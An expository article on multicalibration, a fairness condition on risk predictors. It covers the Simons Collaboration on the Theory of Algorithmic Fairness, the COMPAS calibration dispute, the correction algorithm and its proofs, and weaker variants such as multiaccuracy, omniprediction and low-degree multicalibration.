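# Multicalibration and the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness

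## Calibration, fairness and the Simons collaboration

Multicalibration is a condition on programs that estimate the probability of something happening to a person, such as a hospital stay or a re-arrest. The probabilities have to match how often those events happen, both in the whole population and within each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. Computer scientists Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced the idea in a 2017 preprint and published it in 2018. It has since become a main line of work for the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness, a group of theoretical computer scientists. The Simons Foundation, a private research funder in New York, has supported the group since 2021.

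### Risk scores and calibration

Suppose a health insurer wants to know which of its patients will need to be admitted to a hospital in the coming year. It runs each patient's record through a *predictor*, a function that gives each individual a number from 0 to 1. Users read this number as the probability of an outcome, so they take a score of 0.3 to mean a 30% chance of admission.

Nobody can check that for a single patient, who will either go to hospital this year or not. In the abstract of a Simons Foundation lecture, the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork asked what the probability is of an event that cannot repeat. Without a satisfactory answer, Dwork added, one cannot even specify the goal of an ideal algorithm. Researchers studying multicalibration usually start by assuming that each person has a *true probability*, the chance of the outcome given all the information available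 about that person. They write it as p* or f* and use it in proofs, but no dataset contains it.

Data can test something weaker. Collect all the patients with a score of 0.3 and count how many went to hospital. If the answer is about 30%, and the same agreement holds at every other score, the predictor has *calibration*. Write f(x) for the prediction for person x, and let y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. Calibration then requires, for every value v that the predictor gives out,

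E[y | f(x) = v] ≈ v.

Calibration within a group S is the same requirement, averaged only over members of S. The *group class* is the collection of groups for which the guarantee must hold. It might contain just two groups, women and men, or every group that a small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions about a patient's record) can pick out. A patient can belong to many groups in the class at once.

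A predictor can be calibrated and still be nearly useless. If 30% of all patients go to hospital, a program that predicts 0.3 for every patient is calibrated, but it doesn't help the insurer decide whom to call.

### The COMPAS dispute

Calibration became a public controversy in 2016, when the news site ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that some American courts use to predict re-arrest and inform bail decisions. According to the Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness*, ProPublica reported that COMPAS overestimated recidivism for Black Americans and underestimated it for white Americans. Taken literally, that would be a failure of calibration, but ProPublica's central complaint was about errors. Among defendants who were not later re-arrested, COMPAS had put Black defendants in the high-risk categories more often than white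 defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were re-arrested at about the same rate.

A small invented example shows how both sides could be right. A score takes only two values, 0.8 and 0.2, and is perfectly calibrated in each of two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people score 0.8, and in the second only 20 do.

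| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8: reoffend / do not | 40 / 10 | 16 / 4 |
| Score 0.2: reoffend / do not | 10 / 40 | 16 / 64 |
| High scorers among those who do not reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Low scorers among those who reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

A given score means the same thing in both groups, but a harmless member of the first group is more than three times as likely as a harmless member of the second to receive a high score.

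Jon Kleinberg of Cornell, with Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved in 2016 that better engineering cannot remove the conflict. The argument takes a few lines. Let μ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Let a be the average score among members who have the outcome, and b the average among members who do not. Equal error rates, in the version suited to scores, mean that a is the same in both groups and so is b. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal μ, and that average is a mixture of a and b, so

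μ = μa + (1 − μ)b, which gives μ = b / (1 − a + b).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is a = 1 and b = 0, where the fraction is undefined and the predictor never errs. If the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the predictor cannot meet both requirements.

Kleinberg told the Simons Foundation that the result has since appeared in policy briefs and legislative testimony. The result leaves open which demand to drop, and people who care most about wrongful detention have good reason to keep equal error rates. Multicalibration instead keeps calibration and makes it much stricter, without requiring equal error rates.

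### Between groups and individuals

Calibration needs tightening because it is weak when the groups are few and large. Return to the insurer, and suppose that its patients attend two clinics, with equal numbers of women and men at each. The predictor gives everyone 0.5. The true rates of admission are these:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Men | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
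| Both sexes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An auditor who compares women with men finds perfect calibration, since half of each group go to hospital. Comparing the clinics gives the same result. But the prediction is wrong by 0.3 for all four combinations of sex and clinic. Women at clinic A have four times the risk of women at clinic B but get the same score. If the insurer offers extra care to anyone who scores above 0.6, none of the people at high risk will get it.

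Adding the four cells to the group class reveals the failure, but it is hard to decide how many attributes to combine when defining groups. Twenty yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 2²⁰ cells, a little over a million, so an insurer with a million members would have about one member per cell. There are only 760 groups that fix just two of the twenty attributes (190 pairs, four combinations each), and most of those are large enough to check. Checking them would catch the error in the table but miss a similar error that appears only when three attributes are combined.

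Group fairness compares how an algorithm treats a few groups. Reingold regards it as the most commonly used family of fairness definitions and also the weakest, because an algorithm can treat a group well on average while discriminating against some of its members.

Dwork, Reingold and three co-authors had gone to the opposite extreme in 2012 with *individual fairness*, the requirement that an algorithm treat similar people similarly. It starts from a measure d(x, x′) of how different two people are for the task at hand. For a predictor the condition comes down to

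|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people,

so that scores may differ only as far as the people do. This protects everyone, including people who belong to no group that an auditor thought to name. Someone has to supply d, however, and for the insurer that means knowing how close two patients are in their risk of admission, which is nearly what it wanted the predictor to find out. The condition also limits only differences in treatment. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 satisfies it for any choice of d, so individual fairness alone would not catch the error in the four cells either.

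That left room for an intermediate notion that covers far more groups than anybody would list by hand but relies on recorded outcomes instead of a measure of similarity. Multicalibration is such a notion, and its strength depends on the class of groups. If the class contains only women and men, it is the weak condition that the four-cell example shows to be inadequate. With a class rich enough to single out each person, it would require each person's true probability, which no amount of data could confirm because each person supplies only one outcome. Useful versions fall between these extremes, depending on how many labelled examples and how much computation are available.

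### The collaboration

The Simons Foundation announced its collaboration in June 2020, with Reingold, of Stanford University, as director. Work began in January 2021. The foundation awarded 13 principal investigators a total of $2 million a year for four years, extendable to seven. The investigators work at several institutions and keep in touch through weekly seminars and monthly meetings.

Multicalibration is therefore older than the collaboration by about three years. The two are linked through Reingold, who directs the collaboration, and Rothblum, of the Weizmann Institute of Science, who is one of its principal investigators. The Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting 2022* attributes the notion to "PIs and other members of the collaboration" without giving a date, so a reader could easily mistake it for a product of the grant.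 The work that followed also had funders other than Simons. The Sloan Foundation's grant record *Harvard University* (2020) lists $995,133 to Dwork for a theory of scoring functions based on pseudorandomness and multicalibration, so a member's name on a later paper is not enough to credit that paper to the collaboration.

According to the Simons Foundation's *2024 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*, the theory of multicalibration grew dramatically through close work among the principal investigators and is now a larger research effort than the collaboration itself. The foundation credits "members of the collaboration and others" with a method, presented by Kim in 2022, that uses multicalibration to estimate statistics for a population that the analyst knew nothing about when fitting the predictor.

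The collaboration's stated aims are much wider than one definition of fairness. The Simons Foundation's *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* gives the goal as "establishing firm mathematical foundations" for the area, and lists problems including faulty data, people who game the system, and systems that are unfair even though each part is fair. A speaker at a 2018 conference described 21 definitions of fairness, and more have accumulated since. Reingold thinks the field needs them all, but would also like to group them into families so that a result about one helps researchers understand related ones.

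"This area feels to me a little bit like cryptography in the '80s," Reingold told the Simons Foundation. Cryptographers had done good work by then, but many of the basic definitions were missing, and within a decade they were in place. Cryptography also has many notions of secrecy, each with its use. The comparison is limited, because notions of secrecy can mostly be ranked from weaker to stronger, whereas Kleinberg's theorem concerns two reasonable notions of fairness that exclude each other. The organisers of the first annual meeting were warier, writing that no definition can capture the whole subject and that partial solutions risk legitimising discrimination.

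Much of the members' research has little to do with calibration. Kleinberg has modelled a college system designed only to maximise average performance across generations, with no weight on fairness. It ends up favouring applicants of lower socioeconomic status, because their degrees also improve their children's prospects. Katrina Ligett, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has studied schools that grade strategically to get students into college. A standardised test makes admissions more accurate, but a noisy one can widen the gap between schools. Ligett has also shown that a bank may gain from making some risky-looking loans to learn whether they are risky, because it sees repayment only from people it has lent to. The work of Aaron Roth, of the University of Pennsylvania, is the closest to multicalibration. Roth has extended the question of accuracy across groups to measures of uncertainty,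 such as the width of the range around a recommended drug dose, and to predictors that must learn from one case at a time. Roth and colleagues treat learning one case at a time as a game. An adversary who knows every patient's correct dose chooses the patients' order of arrival to maximise the predictor's error, and the predictor's best strategy becomes the learning rule.

### Meetings and funding since 2022

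The annual meetings in New York show fairly well how the collaboration's interests have shifted. Multicalibration was prominent at the first, in February 2022. Dwork spoke on how to choose a small class of groups that still ensures accurate predictions, and researchers from the Israeli health organisation Clalit described using multicalibration in medical risk models, including one for COVID-19. The second meeting turned to wider subjects such as gig work and voting. The Simons Foundation's *2023 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* mentions a separate workshop on multi-group fairness, planned for that April in Berkeley. The third meeting, in February 2024, reviewed the collaboration's work, and Reingold's opening survey focused partly on multicalibration.

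That retrospective was probably meant to help the foundation decide whether to extend the grant. According to the University of Guelph's summary of the foundation's 2020 call, the foundation would evaluate a collaboration's scientific impact at the year-four annual meeting and might then grant three more years. The grant began in January 2021, so year four was 2024.

The foundation seems to have granted the extension, although its pages on the collaboration do not announce one. The first four years ended at the close of 2024, and the meetings have continued every February since. Unspent money might explain one of these meetings, but probably not all three. The Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences* also lists eight finished collaborations, all of which ran for seven years or longer, and this one is not among them. A seven-year term would last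 until the end of 2027.

By 2025, much of the collaboration's annual meeting was about generative AI. The Simons Foundation's *2025 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* lists three talks on people working with AI systems or on measuring bias in generative models, and one by the philosopher Annette Zimmermann on who gets to decide how companies develop and release AI. Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI presented work on whether a chatbot is fair to the person using it, and reported that reinforcement learning after the main training significantly reduced harmful biases in ChatGPT. None of the published abstracts mentions multicalibration.

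Multicalibration came up again in February 2026, in one of the eight talks at the collaboration's annual meeting. In her abstract in the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*, Charlotte Peale of Stanford describes an equivalence between how multicalibrated a model is and how well it can estimate its own errors, compared with a second model trained to estimate them. The other talks covered topics including food-benefit applications, medical AI, and job-seekers who undersell themselves. The Simons Foundation's *2027 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* lists the sixth meeting for 4–5 February 2027, with Kleinberg and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser among the speakers, but does not yet give the titles of the talks.

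## Proofs about what multicalibration requires and how to reach it

Multicalibration has a weaker relative, *multiaccuracy*, which asks only that the average prediction in each group be close to the average outcome there. Write c(x) = 1 if person x belongs to a group and c(x) = 0 otherwise. A predictor f is multiaccurate with tolerance α if

|E[c(x)(y − f(x))]| ≤ α for every group c in the class.

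Multicalibration applies the same test separately at each predicted value:

|E[c(x)(y − v) | f(x) = v]| ≤ α for every group c and every value v that f gives out.

A single group is enough to separate the two. Suppose that half of its members receive the prediction 0.9 and the other half 0.1:

| | First half | Second half | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| True rate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
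| True rate minus prediction | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

The two errors cancel, so the predictor is perfectly multiaccurate on this group. But neither score matches the actual risk. People with a score of 0.1, for example, have a risk of 0.3.

Both formulas give little weight to errors in small groups. For a group with 1% of the population, the first expectation is at most 0.01, however bad the predictions are. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) used a stricter version that measures the error within the group. Among members who receive the prediction v, the average true probability must lie within α of v, and the definition exempts at most a fraction α of the group from this requirement. Without that limit, a predictor could pass by spreading people over many slightly different scores, each given to too few people to count.

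### The correction algorithm

The true probabilities p* satisfy multicalibration for every class of groups, but nobody can expect to learn them exactly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that a much simpler predictor will do, and gave an algorithm that builds one. It starts from any predictor, even one that gives everybody 0.5, and repairs it piece by piece:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ.
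2. For each group and each interval, collect the members of the group whose current predictions fall in the interval. Call this set a cell, and skip it if it holds less than a share αλ of the group.
3. Estimate the average outcome in the cell from labelled data, and compare it with the average prediction there.
4. If the two differ by more than about α, add the difference to every prediction in the cell, cutting off the results at 0 and 1.
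5. Repeat until every cell passes. Then give everyone in the same interval that interval's average prediction.

A group has at most 1/λ skipped cells, so together they hold at most a fraction α of its members, which is the fraction the definition exempts. The rounding in the last step moves predictions by at most λ, so the final predictor has tolerance α + λ.

Suppose for simplicity that the 0.9/0.1 group is the whole population, with α = 0.1 and intervals of width 0.2. People in the top interval have an average prediction of 0.9 but an average outcome of 0.7, so the algorithm lowers their predictions by 0.2. It then raises the predictions in the bottom interval from 0.1 to 0.3. Every cell now passes, so the algorithm stops.

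The result depends on the starting predictions, though. If the algorithm had started with 0.5 for everyone, it would have stopped immediately, because no group in the class separates the two halves. The insurer's auditor found no error at the two clinics for the same reason.

### Why it stops

Groups overlap, so correcting the predictions for one group can make them worse for another, and the algorithm may return to the same group many times. The proof shows that it does not cycle, because every correction lowers the average squared distance between f and p*.

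Take a cell that holds a share m of the population, and let d be the average of p*(x) − f(x) over its members. Adding d to every prediction in the cell lowers the squared distance by

m·(E[(p* − f)²] − E[(p* − f − d)²]) = m·(2d·E[p* − f] − d²) = m·d²,

where the expectations run over the cell. Cutting off predictions at 0 and 1 can only help, because p* lies in that range. Nobody observes p*, but the expected squared error against actual outcomes exceeds this distance by a constant that does not depend on f, so it falls by the same m·d². In the example each correction has m = 0.5 and d = ±0.2 and lowers the squared error by 0.02.

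In practice the algorithm has only an estimate of d. If the estimate is off by η, the same algebra gives a drop of m·(d² − η²). The algorithm corrects a cell only if |d| is at least α/2, and it estimates d to within α/4, so each correction gains at least

m·(α²/4 − α²/16) = 3α²m/16.

Let γ be the smallest group's share of the population. The smallest cell that the algorithm touches is a share αλ of such a group, so m ≥ αλγ. Setting λ = α makes the gain at least 3α⁴γ/16. A predictor that starts at 0.5 everywhere has a squared distance of at most 1/4, and the distance cannot fall below zero. The number of corrections is therefore at most

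(1/4) ÷ (3α⁴γ/16) = 4/(3α⁴γ),

which is of order 1/(α⁴γ). With α and γ both at 0.1 that allows about 133,000 corrections. This is a worst case, in which every correction hits the smallest permitted cell with the smallest permitted error.

The bound does not depend on the number of groups. The finished predictor is the starting predictor followed by a list of corrections of the form "if x is in this group and the current prediction is in this interval, add this amount". So some multicalibrated predictor is only about 1/(α⁴γ) times as large as the rule for deciding who belongs to a group, however many groups the class contains and however complicated the true probabilities are.

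*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) also contains a version of this argument for gradient boosting, a common method that builds a model by adding small corrections. There too, a calibration violation on a group guarantees a drop in loss, and the result covers both squared error and the logarithmic loss used for classification.

### Reusing the same data

The proof assumes that the algorithm can estimate the average outcome in any cell. This is easy for multiaccuracy, because the groups are fixed before anyone looks at the data, and one sample of moderate size gives good estimates for all of them. In multicalibration, the cells depend on the current predictions, which depend on earlier corrections and therefore on the sample. Suppose that, by chance, 60% of the sampled people in some cell had the outcome, when the true rate is 50%. The algorithm changes the prediction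 for the whole cell to 0.6. Checking the new prediction against the same sample won't reveal the error, because the prediction was set to match that sample, and the error also affects which cells the algorithm checks later. After thousands of corrections, the predictor might look calibrated on the sample but be miscalibrated for the rest of the population.

Drawing fresh data for each correction would avoid this but require far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead used *differential privacy*, a property of randomised procedures under which adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. Dwork, Reingold, Roth and three co-authors had shown in 2015 that it also protects against overfitting, because an answer that hardly depends on any one record cannot depend much on the chance features of a particular sample.

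The algorithm therefore submits its current guess for a cell, without ever reading the average directly, and gets back either a signal that the guess is close enough or a noisy estimate of the right value. The signals reveal little about the sample, so the algorithm can receive a great many of them. The noisy estimates reveal more, but each one triggers a correction, and the stopping argument limits the number of corrections.

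### Searching a large class of groups

Each round still requires searching for a cell with a large error. Checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number, which is impractical for many natural classes. For example, if groups are defined by requiring "yes", requiring "no" or ignoring each of twenty yes-or-no attributes, there are 3²⁰ groups, about 3.5 billion.

A *weak agnostic learner* can replace the list. Given labelled examples, this kind of algorithm finds a rule noticeably correlated with the labels whenever the class contains one. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the labels well. The multicalibration algorithm takes one interval of predictions at a time, labels each person in it with (f(x) − y)/2, and labels everyone else 0. If f is too high for some group in that interval, membership of the group correlates with these labels. If f is too low, membership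 correlates with their negatives. The learner then returns a correlated function h, and moving the predictions in the interval a small step against h lowers the squared error. The function h need not be a group in the class, since any correlated function can be used to lower the error. As *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) sets out in its restatement of the algorithm, if the learner finds no such function for any interval, no group has a large error left and the predictor is finished.

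Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved the converse, that anyone who can learn multicalibrated predictors can do weak agnostic learning. Given labels of +1 or −1, the learner trains a multicalibrated predictor of their average, then outputs +1 where the prediction is positive and −1 where it is negative. Suppose the labels balance overall, but most labels in some large group are +1. Calibration within that group forces many of its predictions well above zero. Calibration over the whole population means that predictions far from zero are right about the labels on average, so their signs correlate with the labels. If the labels do not balance, or the group is tiny, a constant answer is good enough.

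The two tasks are thus equally hard, up to polynomial factors, and agnostic learning is hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm that achieves multicalibration for arbitrary classes needs time at least |C|ᵗ, where |C| is the number of groups and t is some positive constant, so no algorithm can run in time roughly logarithmic in |C| in every case. This is a worst-case result, however, and many standard methods, such as boosting and logistic regression, do well on real data despite similar theorems.

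For a long time nobody knew whether multiaccuracy was as hard. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single multiaccurate predictor can be worthless for learning, even when some rule in the class has a correlation of 1/2 with the outcome. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. The outcome is the last of a large number of coin tosses, and the class contains only rules that depend on the number of heads. These rules are equally correlated with every coin, so a predictor that copies the first coin is perfectly multiaccurate. But it is useless, because the first coin carries no information about the last.

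The 2026 paper nevertheless proves that repeated requests for multiaccurate predictors are enough for agnostic learning. Each new predictor must be multiaccurate within every level of a running average of the earlier ones. Averaging the predictors keeps what they share with the truth and cancels the rest, and after about 1/ε⁵ requests the learner is within ε of the best rule in the class. Multiaccuracy, too, is therefore as hard as agnostic learning, up to polynomial factors.

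Checking somebody else's predictor can be even harder. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) defines a predictor's error as the worst group's total error across all predicted values. For some classes of groups, this error is NP-hard even to approximate, although finding the group that best matches given labels takes only linear time. It is hard because the worst group's predictions may be too high at some values and too low at others, and with k values there are 2ᵏ patterns of signs to consider. A learner can avoid this joint search by reducing the error at each value separately, but a regulator checking a finished model can avoid it only by using a stricter measure that allows a different group at each value.

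### The cost in accuracy

Many fairness conditions force a predictor to become less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration need not. Take any collection of predictors, and let h be the one closest to the true probabilities. Then some multicalibrated predictor f satisfies

E[(f − p*)²] < E[(h − p*)²] + 6α.

The trick is to enlarge the group class. Besides the original groups, f must be calibrated on the sets that h itself defines, such as everyone to whom h gives a score between 0.6 and 0.7. That rules out the lazy solution of predicting 0.5 for everybody when h can do better. The proof also gives

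E[(h − p*)²] − E[(f − p*)²] ≥ E[(f − h)²] − (4α + λ),

so if f ends up far from h, the change was an improvement. An insurer with an accurate but badly calibrated neural network could use it as h and correct its output, without retraining.

How much accuracy can be lost depends on α. At α = 0.01, the theorem allows the error to rise by 0.06, which is large given that predicting 0.5 for everybody produces an error of at most 0.25. Making the increase negligible requires a much smaller α, and the bound on the number of corrections grows as 1/α⁴. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) found that with finite data there is a trade-off between calibration and overall prediction error, and concluded that stopping early is central to controlling it. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares f with the true probabilities rather than with what can be learned from a small sample.

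### Biased data and hidden causes

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues distinguish discrimination already present in the data from discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from the data. They claim to address only the second kind, and call unfair data the most important issue that multicalibration does not address.

The omission matters a great deal in criminal justice. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives the example of police who are unfairly more likely to decide that members of minorities have broken their parole. Even if a predictor trained on those decisions were calibrated on every group, it would reproduce the unfairness, because the error is in the labels y and every test compares the predictor f with y. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), papers on fairness metrics often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure by how much.

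Missing attributes cause a related problem. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, who tend to live in postcodes with high default rates. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default at similar rates. If the bank scores people by postcode alone, a given score implies a similar default risk for both races, yet creditworthy people in poor areas lose out. Multicalibration partly addresses this. If the bank has income data and the class includes income groups, the algorithm will detect that the scores overstate the risk for well-paid people in those postcodes. If the bank never collects the data, the scores can still satisfy multicalibration. This is an acknowledged limitation, and in the extreme case where the only recorded attribute is membership of the disadvantaged group, the guarantee means very little.

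Another criticism, which they credit to Niki Kilbertus and co-authors, is that multicalibration doesn't account for causes, because it depends only on how predictions, outcomes and attributes occur together. Two towns could have identical loan records even if residents of a district default more because their wages are low in the first town, and because lenders charge them higher interest in the second. The same predictor would be multicalibrated in both towns, but the lenders created the risk it predicts only in the second. The authors reply that the criticism applies equally to ordinary calibration and to equal error rates, and that they never meant to offer a general definition of fairness.

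### Error rates and subgroup fairness

Multicalibration does not equalise error rates, and Kleinberg's theorem shows that it generally cannot. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with an artificial example. A year ahead, an algorithm gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecast could hardly be better, but A's mayor complains that A's sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain, while B's were given 20%. They reply that nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance, so it is unreasonable to demand accuracy on the sunny days as a group.

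They also give the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is rare in general but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. If a genomics company equalised errors between the two populations, it would have to weaken accurate warnings to its Ashkenazi customers. The company also shouldn't base its predictions only on whether a customer is Ashkenazi. Multicalibration requires it to predict well within both populations, even if more Ashkenazi customers receive false alarms.

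Both examples are convincing because the true probabilities are an acceptable standard in each. The Ashkenazi population's rate of Tay-Sachs, for instance, is not the result of past injustice. Loan repayment is different, and the paper concedes that a group's low salaries may reflect past discrimination and justify preferential treatment. It suggests that one could apply such a correction to a multicalibrated predictor afterwards, but that would have a drawback. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that calibration is compatible with equalising only one kind of error, such as false negatives, and that any method of doing so is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions.

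Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, independently took the other road and extended parity and error-rate conditions to many groups. Their motivating case follows the pattern of the two clinics. In a population where race and sex are evenly and independently distributed, a program that accepts only Black men and white women looks fair by race and by sex, but it accepts no Black women at all. Their remedy is *subgroup fairness*, which for acceptance rates requires

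(group's share of the population) × |group's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

for every group in the class, where γ is now a tolerance. The version for false positives applies the same formula to people who do not have the outcome. Checking the condition is again equivalent to weak agnostic learning, and therefore intractable in the worst case even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes.

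To train a classifier that meets the false-positive condition, Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which a learner proposes classifiers and an auditor responds by identifying the group treated worst. Using ordinary regression in place of the agnostic learner, they approximately equalised false-positive rates on a crime dataset across all groups that can be defined by a linear rule on 18 protected attributes.

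They regard the two approaches as complementary, but adding groups affects them differently. It pushes a multicalibrated predictor towards the true probabilities, which always satisfy multicalibration. The true probabilities may well violate a parity or error-rate condition, and imposing that condition on more groups adds more requirements they could violate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two populations of students. In one, the strongest students apply to engineering, and in the other they apply to business. Predictions of success might be balanced between the populations as a whole, but forcing the same balance among business applicants, and again among engineering applicants, would penalise qualified students in both populations.

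## Proofs about weaker versions and the data needed

Multicalibration is useful for more than protecting groups. If a predictor satisfies it, a large class of statistical tests cannot distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated with its scores, and people with different goals can all act on the same scores. But full multicalibration takes a lot of data, so much of the theory since 2022 is about which of these benefits remain under a weaker condition that needs less data.

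### Simulated outcomes and many goals

Suppose an auditor receives a list of patients, each with a score and an outcome. The outcomes are either real or drawn at random, using each patient's score as the probability of admission. *Outcome indistinguishability*, introduced by Dwork and co-authors in 2021, requires that no test in a chosen class can distinguish the real outcomes from the simulated ones. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines multicalibration itself this way. For every group c, the triples (c(x), y, f(x)) and (c(x), ỹ, f(x)) must have nearly the same distribution, where c(x) indicates whether patient x is in the group, f(x) is the patient's score, y is the real outcome and ỹ is the simulated one.

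A little algebra connects this to the earlier definition. Let A(x, v, y) be 1 if the test answers "real" for a person x with score v and outcome y, and 0 otherwise. Define a(x, v) = A(x, v, 1) − A(x, v, 0), the effect of the outcome on the answer. Since ỹ equals 1 with probability f(x), the test answers "real" more often on real data than on simulated data by

E[a(x, f(x))(y − f(x))].

If a depends only on group membership, this quantity is the multiaccuracy error. If a can also depend on the score in any way, keeping the quantity small for every test amounts to multicalibration.

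In the group from the previous section, half the members score 0.9 but have a true rate of 0.7, and half score 0.1 but have a true rate of 0.3. An auditor who sees the scores can count the patients who either score high and go to hospital or score low and stay out. They make up 90% of the simulated patients but only 70% of the real ones. An auditor who ignores the scores finds a 50% admission rate in both lists and cannot tell them apart.

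The second benefit concerns decisions. Suppose a phone call costs an insurer $50 and always prevents an admission that would cost $1,000. The insurer should call everyone with a risk above 5%. If prevention takes a $400 home visit instead, the cut-off is 40%. A *loss function* ℓ(a, y) gives the penalty for action a when the outcome is y, and developers usually train a separate model for each loss function. *Omniprediction*, introduced by Gopalan and co-authors in 2022, requires a single predictor to work for a whole family of them. For each loss in the family, a user who takes the action that would be best if the scores were true must do about as well as the best rule for that loss in a benchmark class. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* recounts that the original theorem showed multicalibration implies omniprediction for all convex losses that do not change too abruptly.

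A later proof uses simulated outcomes and needs less:

1. In the simulated data the scores are the true probabilities, so no benchmark rule can beat acting on them.
2. Switching to real outcomes changes the user's expected loss by E[(ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0))(y − f(x))]. The action a depends only on the score, so calibration over the whole population keeps this change small.
3. The same switch changes the loss of a benchmark rule h by E[(ℓ(h(x), 1) − ℓ(h(x), 0))(y − f(x))]. Here the weight ignores the score, so multiaccuracy keeps the change small, provided that its class includes these weights.

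The argument never uses calibration within a group. *Calibrated multiaccuracy*, which combines multiaccuracy with calibration over the whole population, is therefore enough for omniprediction.

### Low-degree multicalibration

In *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, Gopalan, Kim, Singhal and Zhao weakened the condition differently. A predictor has degree-k multicalibration with tolerance α if

|E[c(x) f(x)ʲ (y − f(x))]| ≤ α for every group c and every j from 0 to k − 1.

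Each group then needs only k tests, instead of one for every score. Several known conditions have the same form, |E[c(x) w(f(x))(y − f(x))]| ≤ α, and differ only in which weights w they use:

| Condition | Weights w(t) applied to a prediction t |
|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy, the same as degree 1 | 1 |
| Degree k | 1, t, …, tᵏ⁻¹ |
| Smooth multicalibration | every function with values from 0 to 1 and slope at most 1 |
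| Full multicalibration | 1 on one short interval of predictions, 0 elsewhere |

The smooth version removes an oddity of calibration, which is that a tiny change in predictions can cause a large error. Suppose that half of a population is certain to go to hospital and the other half is certain not to. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. If the predictions change to 0.501 for the first half and 0.499 for the second, every score is wrong by 0.499, although the predictor is slightly better than before. A weight with slope at most 1 can differ by only 0.002 between the two scores, so the smooth error is at most about 0.0005.

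Full multicalibration implies the smooth version, but with a large loss in tolerance. With intervals of width δ, guaranteeing a smooth tolerance of α requires a full tolerance of αδ − δ², which is at most α²/4. For example, a smooth tolerance of 0.1 requires a full tolerance of at most 0.0025.

Degree 2 is already enough to catch the 0.9/0.1 predictor. Treating the group as the whole population, the new test gives

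0.5 × 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.9) + 0.5 × 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.1) = −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08.

The two errors no longer cancel, because the test gives nine times as much weight to the high scores. The predictor is overconfident. Its scores have a variance of 0.16, while the true rates have a variance of only 0.04 if everyone in each half has the same risk.

Gopalan and co-authors proved that degree 2 always rules this out. When α = 0, the test says that E[c·f·p*] = E[c·f²], where p* is the true probability. A squared distance cannot be negative, so

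0 ≤ E[c(f − p*)²] = E[c·p*²] − 2E[c·f·p*] + E[c·f²] = E[c·p*²] − E[c·f²].

In every group, then, the average squared prediction is no larger than the average squared true probability. The test with j = 0 ensures that the average prediction and the average true probability agree, so the predictions vary no more than the true risks do. Degree k gives the same inequality for every power up to k. It is usually impossible to check these inequalities directly, because a group in which everyone has a 50% risk can produce the same records as one in which half the members are certain to be admitted. However, the degree-2 test needs only outcomes and predictions.

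The bound also applies to a statistic that developers like to report, the average score among people who had the outcome. In the example, the overconfident predictor's average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A perfect predictor, which gives the true probabilities, would average 0.58, so the overconfident predictor looks better by this measure. A degree-2 predictor's average cannot exceed 0.58 here.

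Degree 2 also gives a guarantee on accuracy. If the class includes the whole population as a group, then for every rule c in the class

E[(c − p*)²] − E[(f − p*)²] = E[(c − f)²] + 2E[(c − f)(f − p*)].

The last term is zero because the degree-2 conditions make both E[c(f − p*)] and E[f(f − p*)] zero. The predictor's squared error is therefore no higher than that of any rule in the class. The same algebra works for weighted sums of rules, such as a points system that adds points for each group a patient belongs to.

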